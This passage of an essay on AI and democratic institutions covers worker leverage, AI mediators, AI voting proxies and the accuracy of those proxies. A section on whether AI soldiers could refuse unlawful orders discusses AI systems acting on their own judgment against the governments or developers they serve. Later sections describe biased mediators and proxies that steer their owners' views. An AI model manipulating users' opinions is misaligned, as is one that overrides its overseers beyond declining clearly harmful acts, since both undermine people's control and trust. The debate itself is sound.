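The Gulf states also show that being needed doesn't give workers leverage unless they can withhold their work together without being replaced. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce and cannot vote in its elections. Qatar depends on them as a group, but it can deport the ones who cause trouble.

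Other people have gained or kept rights with little economic leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing values, since the suffragettes' campaign, which included bombings, never seriously threatened revolution. In 1977 disabled activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the US government issued rules against disability discrimination that it had delayed for years. Most British pensioners no longer work, yet since 2011 governments have usually raised the state pension by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most younger people expect to draw a pension eventually.

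These cases are strong evidence against the view that people have rights only because they are useful, but they are less reassuring about a fully automated economy. Pensioners' votes count because officials, police and courts would not let a government cancel an election, and because workers could strike if it tried. If nobody's labour were needed, there would be no workers to strike, and perhaps no human officials or police to stop the government.

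Law, habit and parties also protect elections. In Przeworski's account, losing parties accept defeat because they hope to win next time, and most officials obey a court without calculating whether they could safely ignore it. Wealth seems to help too. In data from 1950 to 1990, Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If AI makes everyone richer, people may have even less reason to fight over who governs. But governments in those rich countries also depended on skilled workers, so the data can't show whether wealth would protect democracy without that dependence.

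South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tested all of these protections when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Within hours, 190 legislators, including 18 from his own party, got into the parliament building and voted to cancel the declaration. Crowds had gathered outside, and many of the soldiers he had sent were slow to act. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said parliament had time to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police officers were passive. The law mattered a great deal that night, but it depended on people being reluctant to break it. Elected institutions could probably outlive people's economic leverage by many years if nobody powerful tried to overthrow them, but an automated army would make them much more vulnerable to the first leader who tried.

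### Could AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

An automated army could be reluctant too, if someone built it that way. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. An AI soldier might be better at this than a human in some ways, because it would have no family to threaten and could know the law far better than a conscript does.

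Thousands of copies of one AI system don't provide thousands of independent checks. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If 100 copies of one AI system replaced them, with the same 5% chance of refusing but all making the same choice, the chance of exposure would be only 5%. A well-designed system might refuse far more reliably, but this safeguard would then depend on one design. Using systems from several developers would help, if they didn't share weaknesses.

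A government could also retrain or replace a system that refused, much faster than it could replace an army. For refusal to be a real check, no single office should be able to change the systems that control weapons, and outside inspectors would have to look for secret loyalties in them. Keeping humans in some essential military roles would be another check, though it would make the military somewhat slower.

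Someone also has to decide what counts as "unlawful". If government lawyers decide, the systems will probably obey the people they are supposed to restrain. If the developer decides, a private company can overrule an elected government. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Many people would welcome those bans, but voters chose neither the company's leaders nor its rules. Courts have a better claim to decide what the law means, but a coup may be over before a judge can hear the case.

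A legislature could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on a short list of things that no military or police system may do. The list might include keeping legislators out of their chamber, firing on unarmed crowds and helping a leader stay in office after losing an election. Such rules are much easier to test than a general duty to obey the law. A system that followed them would have refused to keep South Korea's legislators out, and it would not have had to judge whether martial law was valid.

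A short list works less well against a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. An AI system that followed enacted law might have treated Hitler's later decrees as valid. It would have needed to judge for itself when a parliament has stopped being free, and to have the power to act on that judgment against a government claiming a two-thirds majority, in order to refuse them.

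## Can AI strengthen legislatures and citizens' assemblies while people still decide?

Researchers have tested several ways of using AI in which people take part themselves and keep the final decision. If an AI system summarises 4,000 comments on a data centre, the council can still ignore the summary. An automated army, by contrast, is dangerous partly because nobody may be able to overrule it.

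### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it mostly on groups of five people who never spoke to each other. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The machine used the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election.

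Suppose the five people are two builders, two neighbours of the data centre site and the night nurse, and the machine has three drafts.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two builders | Approve | Approve with a night noise limit | Reject |
| Two neighbours | Reject | Approve with a night noise limit | Approve |
| Night nurse | Approve with a night noise limit | Reject | Approve |

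The draft with a noise limit wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only the nurse ranks it first. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

The participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used these to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. One question took about 15 minutes.

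### The 2024 experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. These amateur mediators received some training and a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

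Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first about two-thirds of the time, and a further experiment showed that this wasn't just because they saw it last. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. By the team's measure, their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, slightly more than their share of the group.

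Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one sample the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their groups didn't converge. But reading opinions is different from talking, so we can't conclude from this study that the machine does better than a good conversation. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation matters more than who does it. If so, the machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds and could handle many more people.

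The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, the participants heard no expert witnesses, so it's hard to say whether their new opinions were better informed.

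### Larger groups and a less encouraging result

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss how to use the machine with far more people, but report no new experiment. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. A resident could at least check whether her own table's statement was fair.

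Combining results in stages can let a minority view prevail. If each stage simply followed a majority of six out of ten, a view could win with only 216 supporters out of 1,000 people, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes such an extreme case very unlikely, and the Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow majorities, but the risk would be greater if a town seated people by neighbourhood.

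No outside team seems to have directly repeated the 2024 experiments. A different test, also from Google DeepMind, was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money between charities after five-minute text chats. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups nearly agreed anyway. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but group members did not send more equal numbers of messages when they had one.

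The facilitators also affected where the money went. The share going to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with one kind of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with another. This probably happened because the facilitators kept restating people's proposals, including unusual ones, which made the proposals seem more reasonable. The team wasn't specifically looking for this effect, so someone should repeat the test. But it suggests that a council shouldn't take residents' satisfaction with a mediator as evidence that the mediator was neutral or gave them an equal say.

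### Several statements instead of one

A deeply divided town may be better served by a description of its disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write a slate of statements that represents each view in proportion to how many people hold it. The statements can contradict each other. With n people and k statements, each group of n/k people deserves one statement. For example, if 100 people share five statements, any 20 who agree closely enough should find their view on the slate.

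The exact guarantee is a little weaker. The method matches each statement to 20 people. If 20 night workers would all rate some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, then at least one of them will be matched to a statement that he or she rates 8 or higher.

To achieve this, the method looks for the statement with the highest rating from its twentieth-strongest supporter. It matches that statement to its 20 strongest supporters, sets them aside and repeats the process with the other 80 people. Until it sets aside the first night worker, all 20 are available, so it could choose their statement. It would choose a different one only if 20 people rated that one at least as highly, so that first night worker must rate it 8 or more. The other 19 then lose their protection, because they are too few to claim a statement of their own.

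The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly predict how much any person would agree with any statement, and can find the best statement anyone could write. No model can do this. In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues wrote five statements from the views of 100 Americans, then matched each of 100 new people to one of the statements. Of these new people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

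In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to the first paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show that the guarantee weakens gradually when the model makes mistakes. A group must be somewhat larger to claim a statement, and its members may have to accept one they like somewhat less. They also limit the slate's total length, so a view held by nine people out of ten gets about nine-tenths of the words.

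This is reassuring if the model's mistakes are small for everyone. But Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The guarantee could then be weakest for the residents the council already struggles to hear from.

### Polis, Team Mirai and AI in parliaments

Governments were using simpler systems before language models were good enough for this work. On Polis, an online platform, people submit short statements and vote on each other's, but can't reply. Statistical software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. The company's supporters and opponents formed separate groups, but large majorities of both wanted the government to push taxi firms to improve their service. Rymon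 notes that Singapore and Finland have used Polis too. Language models could summarise such discussions much better, but *Agora* (2026) cites a concern that this would give too much power to whoever interprets the results.

In Japan, a political party has built itself around similar tools. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, where he used an AI avatar to answer voters' questions. His party, Team Mirai, uses AI to gather and respond to citizens' opinions. *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로* (조, 2026), an interview for HuffPost Korea, reports that the party won 11 seats in the 2026 election to the lower house of parliament. Anno still led it that August. The house has 465 members, so Team Mirai can raise issues but can't pass much by itself. But its supporters can vote for another party if it ignores their suggestions, an option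 that users of most consultation websites don't have.

Legislatures and governments have also started using AI for routine work. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system called Ulysses to help sort bills and public comments. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, also in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Provided the councillors had read the text, they were as responsible for it as if a clerk had drafted it. In 2025 the Scottish Government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, and its results closely matched those of human analysts.

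Using AI to draft laws has larger political effects than using it to sort comments. According to Rymon, language models can help legislators detect loopholes and write "micro legislation", small changes of wording that alter how a law works. They could also help lobbyists hide such changes. If members read amendments quickly or not at all, a legislature would need its own system to check each one, and staff who could tell when that system was wrong.

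### Hall's case for better-informed citizens

The political economist Andy Hall has a more ambitious proposal in *Building Political Superintelligence*. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help people and institutions understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively, rather than AI that rules them. Such a tool could follow every council meeting, warn the night nurse when a decision affected her and show her how her councillor had voted. (Hall also wants AI delegates to act for citizens in their absence, which raises further problems.)

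As evidence that information improves government, he cites James Snyder and David Strömberg's research on American newspapers. Where the press covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder. But the voter-information trials that Dunning and colleagues reported had no effect on average, and most American legislators ignored the opinion data that Kalla and Porter offered them. Newspapers may work better because they report all the time and politicians know many people are reading the same story. An AI system that answers the nurse's question privately might inform her without putting pressure on her councillor.

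Hall acknowledges other weaknesses. In his own research, AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters in Japan, apparently because the models could read plenty of material from the party's website but very little from established newspapers. He also worries that AI companies can change their systems whenever they like. His remedies include better tests of how AI handles political questions, deals that give models access to good journalism, and outside checks on the companies. The first two look achievable, but he admits that companies have little reason to accept outside checks unless governments, customers or competitors push them.

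### Who frames the choice?

Any mediator, human or AI, influences a decision by choosing what to ask and what to leave out. AI could spread one mediator's bias much further, because the same system might summarise discussions in thousands of towns. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how small biases can grow as they pass through a social network. It also examines a feature on the platform X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. The explanations leaned anti-abortion, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model, which most readers would have had no way of knowing about.

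According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related worry that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they wrongly thought it was objective, when its ranking method and training reflected its designers' choices. Tessler and colleagues checked for slant in 2024 and found no sign that groups moved towards a position because the machine's statements favoured it. That is good evidence about that system, but weak evidence about one whose owner wants a particular result.

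An AI mediator should be allowed some influence on people's views, since people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes comparing an AI system's influence with that of deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens receives balanced information and discusses it before answering. This is a sensible standard, although someone has to decide what counts as balanced. A town could also let residents add questions before the mediator starts, then give the same residents' comments to systems from two companies and publish both summaries. Where the summaries differed, councillors would know to read the original comments.

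### When agreement is only about words

People can also agree on a statement because it is vague. Suppose a mediator proposes that the data centre should go ahead "if noise at night stays at a reasonable level". The builders and the neighbours might all endorse this, even though the builders think 50 decibels is reasonable and the neighbours think 35 is. A system that searches for the wording with the most support would tend to find such phrases, and one that searched better would find more of them. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that larger groups might get short, bland statements, although the small groups in their experiments did not.

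Other critics object to making agreement the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the machine's design overvalues agreement and limits participation to a private, individual activity. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, and that the machine removes much of this. For example, a builder who has only read a summary may not grasp how losing sleep for a year would affect his neighbour.

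These objections are strong against using a mediator alone, but weaker against using one to prepare people for a meeting. Some people also write more honestly in private than they would speak in front of their boss. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a useful statement could record a group's disagreements as well as its agreements, which a slate does by design. To detect empty agreement, the mediator can ask everyone who endorsed the statement whether it would allow 45 decibels at midnight. Different answers would show that they agreed on the wording without agreeing on a policy.

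### Politics outside the assembly

Henry Farrell, who writes Programmable Mutter, thinks most proposals for AI and democracy leave out politics. He and Hahrie Han argue that these proposals concentrate on polite deliberation among randomly chosen citizens, whereas real democracies are largely struggles over power and resources. His example is a call for proposals from OpenAI, which wanted representative groups to discuss questions such as how its systems should talk about public figures, but did not invite them to decide when the company should release a new model or who should get the profits. Farrell suspects that engineers like citizens' assemblies because a small sample that stands for a whole population resembles the simplified models they build every day.

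His description fits the experiments well. Nobody in the Habermas Machine studies stood to lose a job or a night's sleep, and Tessler and colleagues say they don't know whether people with such stakes would take part in good faith. A builder who learned how the machine worked might exaggerate his views to bring the statement closer to what he wanted. Outside the discussion, the data centre company could still threaten to build elsewhere, and the neighbours could still campaign to unseat the council.

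People can also use AI outside assemblies. Team Mirai, for example, competes for power in elections like other parties. A residents' group could use AI to read the company's planning documents, draft objections and find allies in other towns, which used to require expensive lawyers and consultants. This might not make the contest more equal, because the company can buy more AI than the residents can. But it would help people who want to fight the proposal as well as those willing to discuss it calmly.

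### Input and control

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House official Alex Pascal point out that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". They are discussing AI companies that ask the public for advice. Whoever asks for advice still chooses which topics it can cover, and Lazar and Pascal expect investors' money to settle the important questions. Voters can remove a council, unlike a company, but a council can also consult them only on minor matters such as landscaping.

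The effect of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on what happens to its recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The government then held a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. The government already knew what the members wanted, so better summaries of their views would not have helped them.

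A town could give residents more control by requiring the council to vote publicly on an assembly's proposals and explain any refusal. It could also let residents force a referendum if they found the explanation inadequate. It would be harder to give a global citizens' assembly on AI similar influence, because there is no global government that could be required to respond to its proposals.

### How the arrangement scores

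| Function | Likely effect of AI mediators and information tools |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | None, since voters still elect the council |
| Responsiveness | Better if councillors read the results and have a reason to act on them |
| Accountability | Better if residents can follow each decision, worse if councillors can't explain the AI's advice |
| Political equality | Better for people who find meetings difficult, worse for people whom the model misunderstands |
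| Deliberation | Clearer proposals and some convergence, but perhaps less contact between people |
| Peaceful replacement | None, as long as the council really decides |

The gain in political equality is limited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to write theirs, read the results and come back as the discussion develops. The nurse can do this after her shift instead of attending a hearing, but residents with more free time will still do it more often.

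Everything in the table also assumes that councillors can reject the AI's advice. Lazar and Pascal share Rymon's worry that councillors will just approve it. A council could check by occasionally planting a mistake in an AI report, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their staff. If the report stated twice the site's actual water use and nobody noticed, residents would learn that their councillors had stopped checking. This test would work for an ordinary AI adviser, but a superintelligent one might make mistakes too subtle for anyone in the town to imitate or recognise.

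## Can an AI proxy represent a citizen?

AI mediators still take up people's time, and the night nurse may have none to spare. An AI proxy could act for her while she was at work or asleep, so she could have a say in hundreds of decisions a year. Whether the proxy would represent her depends on how accurately it models her views, and on whether an accurate model is enough for representation.

### From digital twins to "one person, one bot"

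In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which every citizen would have a digital twin, a software model that predicts how they would vote on each bill before parliament. In *Augmented Democracy*, he argues that people can already communicate well enough for direct democracy but lack the attention for it. In Madrid, for example, residents can vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros of public money, but only a few proposals have ever received more than a few dozen votes.

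Hidalgo wanted non-binding experiments. Users would choose a prediction algorithm from an open market, correct its mistakes and withdraw their data whenever they liked. He pointed out that if every twin copied the vote of its owner's elected representative, we would have the same democracy we have now. A country could start there and hand over as many decisions as it wanted.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would go further and let the proxies make law. Each citizen's agent would read and vote on every bill, and the citizen would decide how much freedom the agent had. She sees the agent as something like a hired lawyer, with skills the client lacks, rather than a copy of the client.

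In a book excerpt in AI Frontiers, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the proxy vote without asking its owner when her past behaviour makes her position clear, and ask her when it doesn't. Owners could choose how often it consults them. This works only if the proxy can detect when its prediction may be wrong. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction of the nurse's position, it will vote without asking her.

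Company shareholders could try AI representatives first. Millions of people own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, the paper that reports this figure, proposes that an AI representative estimate how likely each investor is to support a proposal, and that the fund weight these estimates by the money each has invested. A town would have to give everyone the same weight. If three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their chances of supporting a proposal are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the fund's estimated support is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 61%.

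Fulay and colleagues hope that these systems will eventually vote as investors would if they had time to study each proposal. Such a system would be less like a delegate and more like a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, by checking them against what people say they want. A trustee is much harder to check, because an investor who hasn't studied a proposal can't say how she would vote if she had, and so can't tell whether a proxy that disagrees with her is right.

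### What would make a proxy faithful?

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider a proxy faithful, roughly, if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present. They think that testing whether the proxy says what its owner would have said is too strict about style, which the nurse's proxy needn't copy, and too lax about small differences in content, which can build up over several rounds of discussion.

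Their exact standard compares how well people can expect to do:

Gap = | E[g(outcome with the real people)] − E[g(outcome with proxies)] |

Here g measures how much a participant likes an outcome, and E is the average over the ways the discussion might go. The proxies' score is the largest gap across all the decision procedures considered, so a score of zero is perfect.

The rough version can count a coin toss as a perfect representative of the nurse. Suppose 520 of 1,000 residents favour the data centre and a coin toss replaces her vote. The result is the same however the coin lands, so the coin passes the test. The exact version can avoid this flaw if the procedures it considers include picking one resident at random to decide. Her own view would then sometimes settle the matter, and the coin would fail to represent her.

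Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on discussions that the Habermas Machine had mediated among 2,290 people in Britain. They trained language models to write the criticism each person would have made of a draft group statement. One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that rich people would leave if it were too severe. The larger trained model generated the same point, while the smaller one generated only praise for the draft.

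When trained proxies wrote everybody's criticisms, the final statements scored about as well for the participants as before. However, the scores were another model's estimates of how much the participants would like the statements, and the participants did not rate them. The coin problem arose in practice when a proxy replaced only one person. An AI judge found little difference between good and bad proxies, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. Jarrett and colleagues intend their proxies for simulations that help people design better procedures, and say they do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

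### The Habermolt trial

*Habermolt*, a May 2026 paper by Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and colleagues, describes a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views as its memory. It then checks the open discussions at intervals she has chosen and joins those where it thinks it knows her well enough. In each one, it writes a short opinion on her behalf, ranks the group statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one itself.

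The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the comparisons form a cycle, the method in effect gives the least weight to the narrowest victories. When an agent adds a statement later, the site puts it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents look again. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, which triggers a new count. A weekly email shows each user the action that an AI judge considers most likely to have misrepresented her.

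By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649), on a scale where 1 means that two texts are almost the same in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions less alike, and neither did letting users bring agents from elsewhere, whose opinions had a similarity of 0.747.

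Only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, and people willing to do one may have more distinctive views. But 36 people would be very unlikely to start with those four words independently. The agents were probably repeating wording that the underlying model tends to produce on the subject.

Two AI judges considered the statements produced by the vote more representative than those from nine other methods, but also vague. They scored the statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for readiness to be put into practice. A single model given the same opinions and told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges thought its statements represented the agents less well.

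Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, and some may never have checked them. When a user corrected her agent's memory, the agent used the correction in later discussions but did not change earlier opinions based on the same mistake. A user whose agent has joined 200 discussions could therefore have many old opinions to correct.

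### How well can models predict one person?

Presidential elections are a fairly easy test of an AI proxy because people's general politics usually predict their vote. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, short profiles of almost 11,000 American voters from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. The profiles included each voter's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Both models correctly identified about 85% of individual votes in 2020 and somewhat fewer in the earlier years.

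Choices between particular policies are harder to predict. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a test with 267 Brazilians who chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule assuming that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. This is encouraging because the Ostrogorski paradox arises when voters can't separate a party's policies. All the models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without degrees. The models are several years old, so newer ones may do better.

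A proxy could have much more information about its owner than these models had. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people's own earlier answers were at predicting their later ones. That implies people's earlier and later answers matched about 82% of the time. Even a superintelligent proxy can't match both the nurse's answer today and a different answer she gives in two weeks.

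Interviews also help agents predict people's answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that agents given people's interviews and survey answers matched their responses to a general social survey 86% as consistently as the people matched their own, compared with 74% for agents given only demographic details.

These averages make proxies look better at representing individuals than they are. If 80% of a town opposes the data centre, a proxy that always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time without using any information about individuals. A better test is whether it can identify which people differ from the rest. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, matched AI respondents to 14,000 real people in 28 European countries. The AI answers correlated only 0.28 (for Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.26 (for GPT-5-mini) with the matched person's answers, but 0.59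 and 0.55 with the typical answer of people with the same profile.

Suchecki and Florès also cite 19 studies that used much richer information about each person, in which the average correlation was about 0.2. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins did worse on political questions than on most others. The nurse's proxy would therefore tend to vote like a typical nurse of her age. So would the proxy of the colleague on her shift who wants the data centre because her brother is a builder, unless the colleague had told it about him.

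None of these tests used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which can probably make better use of the information they have. But Qi and colleagues found errors that more information about people doesn't always fix. Claude made men look too Republican by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points and women too Democratic, so the gap between them was about three times its real size. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest of these errors by 42% without noticeably reducing accuracy, but leaving out race made errors worse. An instruction not to under-represent people's racial communities doubled the largest racial error in 2020.

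Asking the model again didn't help identify its errors either. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters, including those it got wrong. Schneier and Sanders's proxy therefore couldn't use consistency across repeated answers to decide when to check with its owner.

### When 95% accuracy gives the wrong result

Suppose 52% of residents would vote for the data centre and 48% against, and proxies vote for all of them. Each proxy is 85% accurate, and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one resident makes a mistake about another no more likely. Supporters' proxies get 85% of their votes right, and opponents' proxies wrongly add 15% of theirs:

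0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15 = 0.514

With 1,000 voters, the expected result is 514 votes in favour, give or take about 11, so the proxies will pick the wrong winner about 11% of the time. With a million voters, the expected lead is so large compared with the random variation that they will almost never pick the wrong one.

Now suppose the proxies misread a tenth of the supporters as opponents and are right about everyone else. Measured support falls by 5.2 points to 46.8%.

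| Errors | Accuracy | Support the proxies report | Wrong winner, 1,000 voters | Wrong winner, a million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 51.4% on average | About 11% of the time | Almost never |
| A tenth of supporters misread | 94.8% | 46.8% | Always | Always |

In this example, the more accurate proxies give the worse result. Misreading 4% of supporters would be enough to change the winner, even though the proxies would read 98% of the town correctly.

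Real errors will usually fall between these cases. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters produce a result about as precise as ten independent voters would. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations between models from different families to study committees that judge whether proposals are good. If each agent is right 80% of the time, even a committee of unlimited size would be wrong between about 4% and 18% of the time.

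Independent errors can also do harm, because they pull every result towards 50%. If 70% of residents support a bypass, proxies that are 85% accurate will report about 64% support. A rule requiring two-thirds support would block the bypass even though enough residents support it.

A statistician who knew the error rate could correct for this, but the corrected figure would be an estimate of opinion rather than a count of votes. The town could get a similar estimate by asking 1,000 randomly chosen residents, without building 30,000 proxies. Proxies are worth building only if they give each resident some control over what is done in her name.

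### Would it still be her vote?

Suppose the nurse's proxy predicts her perfectly. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that something would still be missing, because politics shapes citizens as well as adding up their preferences. It cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer, who valued juries for what they taught jurors even though he thought judges made fewer legal mistakes. People learn to judge public questions by deciding them with others and living with the consequences. If a proxy decides for a citizen, it may record her opinions accurately without her ever having had to defend them.

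The best recent evidence only partly supports this. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities by joining a discussion with AI agents, sending a proxy after an interview, or giving an interview to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 when they sent a proxy. So people who send proxies can still change their minds, perhaps while answering questions or reading the result, though some of the change may come from people giving slightly different numbers the second time.

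Participants rated taking part at 7.6 out of 10, the proxies at 6.9 and the single system at 6.1. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt their agent had been "steamrolled". No one talked with other humans in the study, so the study can't show how much a proxy would lose by missing a real town meeting.

It also matters what the proxy replaces. The nurse has never been to a planning hearing, so a proxy can't take that experience from her, and its questions might get her interested. The fifty or so residents who do go would lose more if they began staying at home. Cosmos Institute accepts that AI can help people start taking part, for example by making planning documents easier to understand.

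A related objection is that predicting a vote only provides information about an act the citizen still has to perform. The nurse's husband may know exactly how she would vote, but if he fills in her ballot without asking, she hasn't voted. She could also have surprised him, and a prediction based on her past leaves her less room to do that.

This objection is decisive against a government that builds models of its citizens and counts them as votes. It is weaker when the nurse has chosen a proxy and told it what it may decide. British voters who can't get to a polling station can already appoint someone to vote for them, and that vote counts as theirs because they authorised it. The law lets one person act as proxy for at most four others. An AI company whose model voted on behalf of half the town would have the kind of power this limit exists to prevent.

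### A proxy that changes its owner's mind

The nurse's proxy would also be one of her main sources of information about politics, so it could nudge her views towards its predictions and make them come true. Schneier and Sanders warn that people could start to believe the AI's version of their preferences, and that this could push them towards extreme views. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes.

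Friends, newspapers and parties also influence the nurse, but they don't cast her vote. She could use one AI system for information and another to vote, but both might have the same leanings. Those leanings may also be hard to identify. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and the official booklets for 48 referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but were closer to the centre on the referendums, and a model's position on one didn't predict its position on the other.

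### Better proxies, more power

If proxies argue and bargain as well as vote, the nurse's influence will depend partly on how good her proxy is. Anthis and colleagues ran almost 6,000 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. An agent moved the final budget closer to what its owner wanted if the owner told it to write more, cooperate less or ask for exact figures. Speaking later also helped. Telling the agent to exaggerate worked less well than having it state the owner's real figures. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had the least.

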